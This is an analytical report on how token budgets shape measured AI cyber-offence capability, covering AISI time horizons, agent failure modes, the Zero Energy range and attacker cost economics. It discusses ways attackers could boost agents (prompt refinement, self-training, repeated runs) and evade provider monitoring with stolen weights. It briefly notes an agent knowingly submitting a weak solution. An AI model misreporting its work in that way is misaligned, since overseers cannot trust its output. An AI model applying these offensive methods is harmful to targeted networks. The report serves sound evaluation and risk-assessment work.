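Suppose two frontier models came out a year apart, with horizons of 15 minutes and 2 hours at 2.5M tokens. That is an eight-fold rise, or three doublings in a year. At 50M tokens, the older model reaches only 30 minutes and the newer one reaches 14 hours. That is a 28-fold rise, or about 4.8 doublings, so the trend is 60% steeper.

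AISI found that the frontier trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50M tokens than at 2.5M. That percentage doesn't apply to AISI's better-known estimate that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, which covers models since late 2024 and leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which exceeded the trend. For the past year's models, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5M tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50M. So even at 2.5M tokens, horizons doubled much faster than every 4.7 months.

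The figures are hard to extend over a full year. At one doubling every 91 days, the horizon at 2.5M tokens would have doubled 4 times in a year, and a trend 60% steeper would have given 6.4 doublings at 50M. The horizon at 50M is now seven times as long as at 2.5M, a difference of only 2.8 doublings. Subtracting the 2.4 extra doublings gained over the year leaves 0.4, so a year ago the larger budget would have made the horizon just 1.3 times as long.

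If the horizon had doubled every 67 days all year, the other two figures would imply that the larger budget shortened it. Extra tokens can only add successes, so the faster end of the range is inconsistent with those figures. The evidence that newer models gain more from a large budget is stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of 60%.

The pace is also uncertain at a fixed budget. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026, new models had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model would give a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

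Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, based mostly on measurements at 2M tokens. Its researchers think GPT-5.3 Codex's jump at 10M tokens suggests they are still underestimating the rate of progress. The jump alone shows only that they underestimated that model's horizon. To show that they also underestimated the rate, they would need to give older models 10M tokens and find a smaller gain than GPT-5.3 Codex's. AISI's comparison does include older models, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend, for the same reason, comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

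### What newer models gain

McFadyen and colleagues split improvement between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. They calculated how each changes in newer generations and whether the change depends on task difficulty. The table shows their results for the CTF challenges.

| Component | How they measure it | Effect of newer generations on CTFs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of tasks solved in at least two runs | +0.488 |
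| Reliability | Share of runs that succeed, on tasks within reach | +0.218 |
| Efficiency | Logarithm of output tokens per success, on tasks within reach | −0.599 (fewer tokens) |

The three effects are measured on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared. All three are statistically clear improvements. The gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder tasks. The token savings were also larger on harder tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker.

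Newer models' gains are concentrated on hard tasks partly because the researchers define a task's difficulty by how often the models in the study solve it. If older models already solve a task in every run, newer ones cannot improve on it. This makes the contrast between easy and hard tasks less informative, but it does not undermine the finding that newer models solve tasks that older ones could not.

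The efficiency result also depends on which tasks each model solves. Suppose an older model solves only task A, using 100,000 tokens. A newer one solves A with 50,000 tokens and also solves a harder task, B, with 400,000. The newer model's average is 225,000 tokens, even though it used half as many tokens on the task both solved. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on tasks that every model could solve. The reduction in token use on CTFs was similar, but the link with difficulty was less stable.

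Across the six benchmarks, newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving tasks more reliably, while efficiency gains were less consistent. CTFs were an exception, with the largest efficiency gain of the six. This makes it harder to predict how a cap will affect a new cyber model. A small cap limits a model more if it can solve harder tasks, because many of those tasks take more tokens, but less if it solves familiar tasks with fewer tokens.

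AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Some of those declines could be chance, since each task had only a few runs and two equally good models will often differ by one or two successful runs.

### When raising the cap makes little difference

If a suite is too easy, a model can solve nearly everything before it reaches the cap. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could solve nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's CTF suite, even under the 2.5M cap. The suite's difficulty therefore limited their measured horizon more than the cap did. AISI could not tell at what task length the models' success would start to fall, because it had no tasks long enough, and its error ranges were very wide at the upper end.

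AISI kept the cap partly because, together with a simple scaffold, it lowers success rates enough to keep horizons measurable. But on a suite that models would otherwise solve almost completely, a capped score mostly measures how efficiently they use their budget. Testing whether they could solve harder problems requires harder tests, which AISI has been developing.

The May results are hard to reconcile with the July estimate that the frontier's 80% horizon is about 2 hours at the same 2.5M cap. Two models solved nearly all the tasks of eight hours or more in May, so their horizons would seem to be much longer. The Decoder lists one of them, GPT-5.5, among the models in the July results, so leaving out both models can't explain the discrepancy.

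The July figure might come from the fitted trend, which doesn't have to pass through the strongest models. A model could also solve the longest tasks and still have a short estimated horizon if it fails enough shorter ones, and AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly. Either explanation is plausible because the longest group has only six tasks. The rise from 2 to 14 hours is therefore better evidence that the budget affects the horizon than of any particular model's ability.

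At the other extreme, a task may be too hard for a larger budget to help. *CryptanalysisBench* retested its strongest model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, with sixteen hours per task instead of two. The model succeeded on 47 of the 49 tasks in the first tier, up from 42. Most of the improvement came in the second tier, on ciphers weakened by removing some of their rounds, the repeated steps that scramble a message.

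Mythos 5 also broke nine more of the second tier's original, full-strength schemes, but mostly by exploiting mistakes in their code. The extra hours did not enable it to break the full-strength ciphers themselves. In some of the remaining failures, the attack was sound but would take more than sixteen hours to compute, while in others no practical attack on the cipher exists.

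## When does more spending stop helping?

Extra tokens raise a score only if the agent uses them on something that could work. On a CTF challenge, the agent guesses at a weakness, writes code to test the guess, reads the result, and then builds on it or tries another idea. Suppose it can think of 20 possible weaknesses in a website, only one of them real, and each takes 500,000 tokens to test. A cap of 2.5M tokens allows five tests, which gives the agent a one-in-four chance of reaching the right one. A cap of 10M is enough for all 20. Spending more than that helps only if the agent has new ideas.

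Each test also guides the next one, because a failed exploit often produces an error message that rules out some explanations and suggests others. In July 2026, AISI wrote that gains from extra tokens appear strongest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics. The gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, late or noisy, though AISI treats this as an open question.

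Long attacks also depend on the agent keeping good records. An agent may find a password early and need it millions of tokens later, after its context has been compacted into a summary. If the summary omits the password, the agent has to find it again.

### How agents waste tokens

The simplest way for an agent to waste inference is to repeat a tool call and get exactly the same result. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this happens. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the scaffold summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens.

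The team also tested why by copying 300 points from these runs and deleting the record of the agent's latest call from half of the copies. The agent repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. But good records don't fully prevent repetition. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

Runs with such loops fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with loops and 12% of runs without them. But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of runs with a loop fell to 6.1% and the agent took a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B improved more, from 37.7% to 44.8%. For the small model, loops mostly wasted money on tasks it would have failed anyway.

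These were not hacking tasks, and the scaffold summarised far more aggressively than McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold, which had a threshold of 130,000 tokens. The loop rates are therefore weak evidence of how often AISI's agents repeat themselves.

An agent can also persist with the wrong approach. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a security task in which an agent must find a value on a web service, carry out eight other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed because it kept trying to log in over SSH, a remote-access protocol, and never explored the web services. When given a short message explaining which services used which protocol, it found the value in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when given an equally long message with no useful information. Once the agent had the value, it finished the task in almost 98% of runs.

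Starting over might have helped as much as the hint. If each attempt independently had a 65.5% chance of finding the value, at least one of three attempts would find it 96% of the time. Shao and colleagues did not test this or raise the limit of 90 commands per run. The same hint made the agent less likely to find the value with Gemini 3.7 Flash, so an explanation of why one model wastes effort may not apply to its successor.

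*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which draws on 2,518 agent runs, describes how one early error compounds through the later steps that depend on it. If each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that the agent never corrects, 36% of 50-step runs avoid such mistakes, compared with fewer than 2% of 200-step runs. After such a mistake, a larger budget helps only if the agent uses it to find the mistake or start again.

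*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks outside cybersecurity, gives a rough idea of which problems are most common. Among 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, it found poor exploration in 38, trouble using earlier information in 27, and repeated invalid actions in 13 (some runs had more than one problem). In most of these runs, the agent had settled on a mediocre strategy too early, and more tokens would not necessarily have made it reconsider.

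Longer histories can make an agent worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites work on web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window, but the agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

### Why the gain differs between fields

The table gives the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on all five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with their uncertainties. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level academic questions. The last column is each gain divided by the number of times the budget doubled.

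| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.03 |

A low typical budget doesn't by itself predict a large gain. HealthBench has the lowest typical budget of the five, yet the models tested on it gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens. They had no tools, so they could not look anything up or test an answer. If a model doesn't know how two drugs interact, thinking longer won't supply the fact. McFadyen and colleagues consider this explanation plausible, but note that the automated grader or the scaffold could also explain the small gain.

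The table also makes TerminalBench scores look less responsive to budget than they are, because the TerminalBench budget rose by only 37% while FrontierMath's rose tenfold. The gains per doubling of budget are similar on the two benchmarks, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10M tokens.

SWE-Bench Pro's small gain is measured from a typical budget that is already large. In its July post, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1M to 10M tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. More spending does improve performance on software tasks, but the published budgets already capture much of the gain.

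The averages are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures in their table. If these are standard deviations across the six models, the average gain on FrontierMath has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If they are standard errors, the true gain could be close to zero. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training.

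The scaffold stopped a run when another model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When agents learned whether their answers were right, about 1% of failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro used up their 30M tokens, compared with 14% on FrontierMath and 39% on TerminalBench. Nearly all the other failed runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer.

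Raising the cap cannot help a run that stops before reaching it. The flat result on SWE-Bench Pro therefore shows that these agents ran out of new answers, not that another 14M tokens of work would be useless. The plateau is partly due to the models, since the scaffold had invited them to try a substantially different approach after each submission. The stopping rule also contributed, because a scaffold that forced a change of approach might have got better results from the same models.

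### One long run or ten shorter ones

An evaluator or attacker can spend a budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter ones. A long run lets the agent build on earlier work, while a new run gives it a chance to avoid an early mistake. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run on the full budget with ten runs on a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

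| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Gain in points | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | About 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5M to 10M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23M to 30M |

Splitting the budget across runs helped much less on the last three benchmarks, where agents work in a persistent environment, creating files, running programs and building on the results. Each new run has to repeat that work, so ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was large enough for each to make real progress.

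The comparison probably favours the shorter runs, because it matches the tokens allowed rather than the tokens used. If an agent starts repeating itself and stops after 2M tokens, one run with a 30M budget uses only 2M, while ten runs with 3M budgets use 20M in total.

HealthBench's large gain is also doubtful because its grader, a small language model, gave noisy scores. On answers where two stronger models agreed, the differences between its scores and theirs had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. One passing score out of ten was enough to count as a success, and ten noisy scores are more likely than one to include a score that is too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low, but that is true of an average, not of a test that requires only one pass in ten.

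Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. The reported correlations imply that, of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, the newer model gained less in 13 on TerminalBench, 12 on FrontierMath and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. Chance could easily produce the SWE-Bench Pro result. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, but the test had only 12 problems, so a single problem can determine which approach does better.

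McFadyen and colleagues left their cyber data out of this comparison. CTF agents also work in persistent environments, so each run probably needs a substantial budget before a restart is worthwhile. This matters most in long attacks. For example, ten runs of 10M tokens each would all fall short of the 30M minimum that AISI observed for completing The Last Ones.

The size of the effect can't be carried over to isolated CTF challenges, because it depends on whether the same tasks fail every time. In AISI's example, a model reaches 30% success at 50M tokens, and the logarithmic rule gives about 12% at 5M. Replacing one 50M run with ten 5M runs would raise the share of tasks solved at least once from 30% to 72% if the model had an independent 12% chance on every task in each run. If it solved the same 12% of tasks in every run, the share would fall to 12%.

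One model's varying results on InterCode rule out the most pessimistic case for that model, but agents may fail harder challenges more consistently.

### METR's test with four times the tokens

The clearest evidence that a larger budget can fail to help comes from software tasks. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026), METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It compared those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models.

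METR found no clear difference between its own scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5%.

Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8M tokens, and its score with Claude Code was still rising near that limit. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32M tokens, but the time horizon barely changed. If the horizon had grown with the budget as quickly as in AISI's cyber tests, it would have become about 2.3 times as long.

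One possible reason is that the agents could see how many tokens they had left. METR points out that an agent short of tokens may hurry to submit what it has, producing a burst of successes just before the cap. With a larger budget, the same successes might simply come later, so a curve still rising at the cap doesn't always mean that a higher cap would raise the score. Rushing is less likely to matter on a CTF, where a half-finished attack yields no flag to submit.

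The transcripts also show poor use of resources. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was weak, and submitted it anyway. In several others, it could query a function only a limited number of times and used up most of the queries with a script that never printed the results.

The 32M measurement covers one model and one scaffold, and METR calls it preliminary. It also starts from 8M tokens, more than three times the cap in AISI's lower-budget estimates, so some of the gain may have come at smaller budgets. A larger budget should matter most on the longest tasks, and the suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. That is more than double the previous number, but still few for detecting a gain limited to long tasks.

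### Where weaker models stall

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a more direct example of a limit to how much more spending helps in cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes tests of two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on The Last Ones with up to 100M tokens per run.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11. Then it stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, a model released less than seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5. Neither model could catch up by using the rest of its budget.

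GLM-5.2's results on isolated challenges did little to predict this. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 challenges with 2.5M tokens per attempt, and Opus 4.6 remained its closest match on a larger set with 50M. Two models can therefore perform similarly on short tasks at both budgets but differ in how far they get through a long attack.

AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not plan and keep track of a long attack. Each step depends on the one before it, so one missing skill can block the rest of the attack. A missing skill would be the more likely cause if most runs stopped at the same step, while stops at many different steps would point to poor planning or memory. An average over ten runs can look the same in both cases.

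The scaffold may also have contributed. Opus 4.6 got past step 11, so the test doesn't stop every model there, but a scaffold can suit one model better than another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and says it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

An evaluator has to change either the model or the scaffold, and keep the other fixed, to tell which one causes a plateau. If the same model gets further with a different scaffold or a better summarising method, the first scaffold was at least part of the cause. If several well-designed scaffolds stop at the same point, as they roughly did in METR's comparison, the model is the more likely cause. An evaluator could also give GLM-5.2 the result of the step where it stalls, much as Shao and colleagues supplied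 a hint, and see whether it completes the remaining steps.

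## What could a well-funded attacker afford?

An attacker needs only one run to succeed, so if the model stalls, they can keep paying for new runs until one works or the money runs out. An evaluator has to spread the same money over a whole suite of challenges. AISI would need $3,550 to test one model on its 71 CTF challenges. At the average price of $10 per run, an attacker could spend that amount on 355 runs against a single target.

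AISI's partner Irregular paid similar prices in their joint experiment. Its runs of up to 1,000 turns cost an average of less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100.

Newer models can cost much more. In December 2026, AISI published results from a new cyber range called Zero Energy. The median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1M tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, a run that used a full 50M-token cap would cost about $115. If every run in the 71-challenge suite did so, the evaluator's bill would rise from $3,550 to about $41,000.

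The table shows how many runs an attacker could buy at each price. The $60 column uses AISI's stated upper limit for its 50M-token runs.

| Money | Runs at $10 | Runs at $60 | Runs at $168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 16 | 5 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 1,666 | 595 |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 16,666 | 5,952 |

Even at the highest of these prices, $1 million buys far more attempts at one target than any evaluator makes at one challenge.

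### Why 100,000 runs are not 100,000 chances

If each run had the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a 1% chance of success, 299 runs would give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and cost about $3,000 at $10 each. But the chance per run varies between targets, and the attacker doesn't know what it is for their target. Suppose the model can break half of all targets, with a 5% chance per run, and can never break the other half. After 59 failed runs, the chance that this target is breakable has fallen from 50% to about 5%, so a sensible attacker would stop there, however much money was left.

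A real target may also change after a failed attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls such targets stateful. Its examples include a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords and a website that blocks an attacker's address after a suspicious query. A program file that the attacker has copied is non-stateful, because the attacker can restore it and try again as often as they like.

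CTF challenges are nearly always non-stateful, since the evaluator resets them before each run. Results from repeated runs therefore apply best to work an attacker can do in private, such as searching a copy of some software for flaws. Against a live network, the attacker may get only one good attempt. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can still prepare by gathering information about the network, building an imitation and practising on it. A large budget pays for better preparation, but how much that helps depends on how closely the imitation matches the real network.

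### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped with the work, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines.

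CTF designers plant a weakness for the player to find, but AISI planted no route through Zero Energy. The NCSC's reviewers had not found a complete route to the goal, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The agents started on a computer equipped for hacking, with a network connection but no login details. Their goal was to recover the hash, or scrambled stored form, of the password for the main administrator account in the research section.

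Two models released in 2026 managed this in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted none would.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

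Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this range, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about 5% of the time.

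The token caps that evaluators commonly use would have greatly lowered these scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1M tokens, so at least six of its twelve runs would have exceeded a 50M cap, and the model could have scored 50% at most. At the median run's price per token, the $50 run would have used about 22M tokens, so a 10M cap would probably have reduced the score to zero. The model would then have appeared unable to break into the network, although it can do so reliably on a budget of a few hundred dollars per run.

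A misconfigured router in the range helped the agents by letting them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no passwords. AISI says this meant the models started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

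AISI says the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways it had not seen on its earlier ranges, which suggests that they can do more than the test revealed. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI also notes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

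Both Astra models solved every completed run, so spending more could not have raised their scores, though it might have let them succeed on a harder range. The results are therefore a "floor" for the models' skill under these conditions. A criminal using the models might achieve less, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and the router error made the start easier.

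### A newer model or a larger budget?

AISI's Zero Energy range separated models that looked similar on shorter tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws, they averaged 85% and 100%. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Similarly, GLM-5.2 had kept up with Opus 4.6 on isolated challenges but not on The Last Ones.

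The test suggests that switching from Sol to Astra would have helped an attacker facing a network like Zero Energy more than buying additional runs with Sol. But on The Last Ones, giving Opus 4.6 ten times the tokens added about three-quarters as many steps as eighteen months of new models had. Spending more on inference can therefore make up for using an older model on some attacks, but the money is wasted if the attack depends on a skill that model lacks.

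However, a short series of failures doesn't prove that the skill is missing. A model that succeeds in one run out of 20 would have a 54% chance of failing twelve times in a row. An attacker who could reset the target would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 59 runs, which would cost about $24,000 at $400 each. An evaluator who ran the model twelve times could therefore easily report that it can't do a task that an attacker with a moderate budget could use it to complete. Zero Energy's results for Sol are compatible with either a missing skill or a low success rate.

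Many individuals could afford the Astra models' costs of $168 or even $429, so on this range an attacker with the right model would not have needed to be rich.

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra was more reassuring than AISI's results might suggest. It judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Irregular's and AISI's findings may be compatible, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had at least one important Windows protection turned off. They give reason not to assume that a model that succeeds on one protected network will succeed on others.

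### What else an attacker can buy

An attacker can also spend an inference budget on experiments with the agent itself. In May 2025, Wei and colleagues published a test of how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. They put the cost at under $36. The agent could use feedback from its own attempts but got no help from people, outside information or stronger models.

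The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in an existing CTF scaffold, after removing the tool that let the agent give up. The main test used challenges from InterCode, which come from a competition for high-school students. The researchers discarded ten unsolvable tasks, used 54 to improve the agent, and tested it on the other 36.

The table compares five ways to spend an inference budget. The last column shows which of them an attacker could use against a stateful target, where only one attempt counts.

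| Method | What the attacker does | Usable with one attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Starts again until a run succeeds | No |
| More turns | Lets each run continue for longer | Yes |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite the task instructions after each failure | No |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful runs | Yes, beforehand |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the steps the scaffold follows | Yes, beforehand |

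The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks per attempt, or about 21 of 36. Prompt refinement was the most effective method, since the model could use information from each failure in its next attempt. Within the eight hours, it raised the success rate to at least 81%, or about 29 tasks, a relative increase of more than 40%. Repeated runs and additional turns also helped, with diminishing returns.

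Part of the gain comes from a change in how the team counted success. The 58% is the average for a single attempt, while a refined or repeated agent gets credit for a task if any of its attempts succeeds. Counting any success fairly represents an attacker whose target can be reset, but it overstates how much the agent improved at a single attempt. The gains were much smaller where only one attempt counted.

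The study also illustrates how far repeated runs can fall short of independent chances when the same tasks keep failing. Citing earlier work, Wei and colleagues say that the share of tasks solved within k attempts often follows a curve that can be written as

share solved ≈ exp(−c / k^b)

where c and b are positive. For an agent that solves 58% at the first attempt, c is about 0.54. If b were 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, ten attempts would solve about 84% of tasks. If every task had an independent 58% chance each time, ten attempts would solve more than 99.9%.

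The team trained the model on only 33 successful runs, collected from the 54 practice tasks. After five passes through these runs, the model outperformed the original on the test tasks. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, so repeated attempts helped less. An attacker who spends money on training can therefore get less value from paying for further runs.

Workflow refinement also worked, even though the model was redesigning its own scaffold. Progress was erratic because the only guide was the success rate on the practice tasks, which varied a good deal by chance. An attacker would need to spend heavily on repeated tests to tell whether a scaffold was better or had just scored well by chance.

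The percentages come from an early, fairly weak model and an easy set of challenges. An agent that already solved 80% of the tasks could improve by at most 25% in relative terms, so the 40% figure can't be used as a general correction. The study's more durable finding is that an attacker with a downloadable model can make cheap improvements that no fixed test setup includes.

The effect of human expertise is harder to estimate. Wei and colleagues note that a real attacker could read the failed runs and rewrite the agent's instructions by hand, or add tools such as a web browser. An expert who sees that an agent has spent hours on a dead end can redirect it with one sentence, which may help more than a tenfold increase in budget. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy results can't be used to estimate this effect.

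### Criminals, companies and states

A criminal group that wants a profit will compare the cost of a run with what it expects to gain. If p is the chance of success and V is the value of a success to the group, inference is worth buying when

p × V > cost of the run

A criminal group that spends $168 on a run to win $200,000 needs only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of success to cover the price of inference. Criminals collectively have the money for many such runs. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay, transfers more than $1 billion a year from victims to attackers. One percent of that would pay for about 60,000 runs. A group is probably limited more by its supply of skilled people, its access to the victim's network, and its ability to collect the money safely than by the price of inference.

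Criminals seeking profit also have a reason to spread their spending across many targets, because a group that fails against one company can usually move on to a weaker one. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, which covers the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and exploitation of remote services. Attackers who choose the easiest victims may care more about the price of repeating a simple attack thousands of times than about whether $1 million could break one hardened network.

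A state may want access to one particular network, such as a power company's or a ministry's, and have no acceptable substitute. It can keep a team on the target for months, build a detailed imitation to practise on, and spend more than the stolen information could sell for. It can also run models on its own computers, where no provider can monitor their use. The high-spending end of a capability curve, where each further gain in success rate is expensive, therefore matters most for states. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, and thinks Russia, China or other hostile states will probably be behind them.

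Companies vary more, from security firms to firms that sell hacking tools to governments. Security firms employ experts and have lawful reasons to search for flaws, including the bug bounties that software makers pay for reported flaws. Both kinds of firm can spread the cost of finding one flaw over many customers, so they can justify long searches that would be too expensive for a single attack. Their lawful business may also make their requests to an AI provider look routine, which helps an attacker more than a slightly larger inference budget.

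These groups overlap, since a state can hire a company and a criminal group can sell access to a state. A label such as "well-funded attacker" is therefore not enough to set a test's budget. The evaluator also has to decide how many targets the attacker has, how often they can try, and whether experts will help.

### Does expensive inference keep weaker attackers out?

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if AI progress depends more on computing for inference (running models) and less on computing for initial training. The effects depend on whether developers use the extra inference inside the laboratory to train better models or customers use it after release to get better results from existing ones.

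If customers use most of the inference compute, having a model is worth less on its own, because someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals the weights of a closed one, must still pay to run it at the level where it performs best. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that rapid growth in this kind of inference would make open-weight models, and the security of closed models' weights, somewhat less important. Such growth would also reduce the impact of the first human-level models, because their work would be expensive at first. Ord had made the same argument, with the same distinction between the two uses of inference, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025.

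Ord also expects access to AI to become more unequal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that rich and poor Americans drink the same Coke. He thought the same had been true of AI, but that this was ending as OpenAI introduced a subscription tier at ten times the price.

Current hacking costs only partly fit this argument. A price of $168 excludes very few attackers, so stolen Astra weights would be useful to many people who could never have trained the model. In AISI's illustration, week-long work takes billions of tokens, which would cost more, but at $2.30 per million, five billion tokens would still cost only $11,500. The cost would start to exclude people if an attack needed thousands of such runs. An attacker with a stolen model would also need suitable hardware but would avoid the provider's monitoring, which may be a greater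 advantage than cheap inference.

### How falling prices change the budget

The price of a long run depends heavily on discounts for stored input. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* lists Sol's July 2026 prices as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with 90% off for stored input. At those prices, a 50M-token run with 47.5M tokens of stored input, 2M of new input and 0.5M of output would cost about $49, excluding the fee for storing the input. Without the discount, it would cost about $263.

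An attacker could also use cheaper models. Sol averaged $1.04 per task on a general set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored one point higher. Sol's smaller versions, Terra and Luna, averaged $0.55 and $0.21. These are not hacking tests, and a model that is cheaper per task can cost more per success if it fails more often. The attacker cares about cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

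On Zero Energy, the median cost fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour of running time, so the saving came mainly from GPT-6.2 Astra finishing sooner. Attacks can therefore become cheaper through faster completion as well as lower token prices, and a price list would show only the lower token prices.

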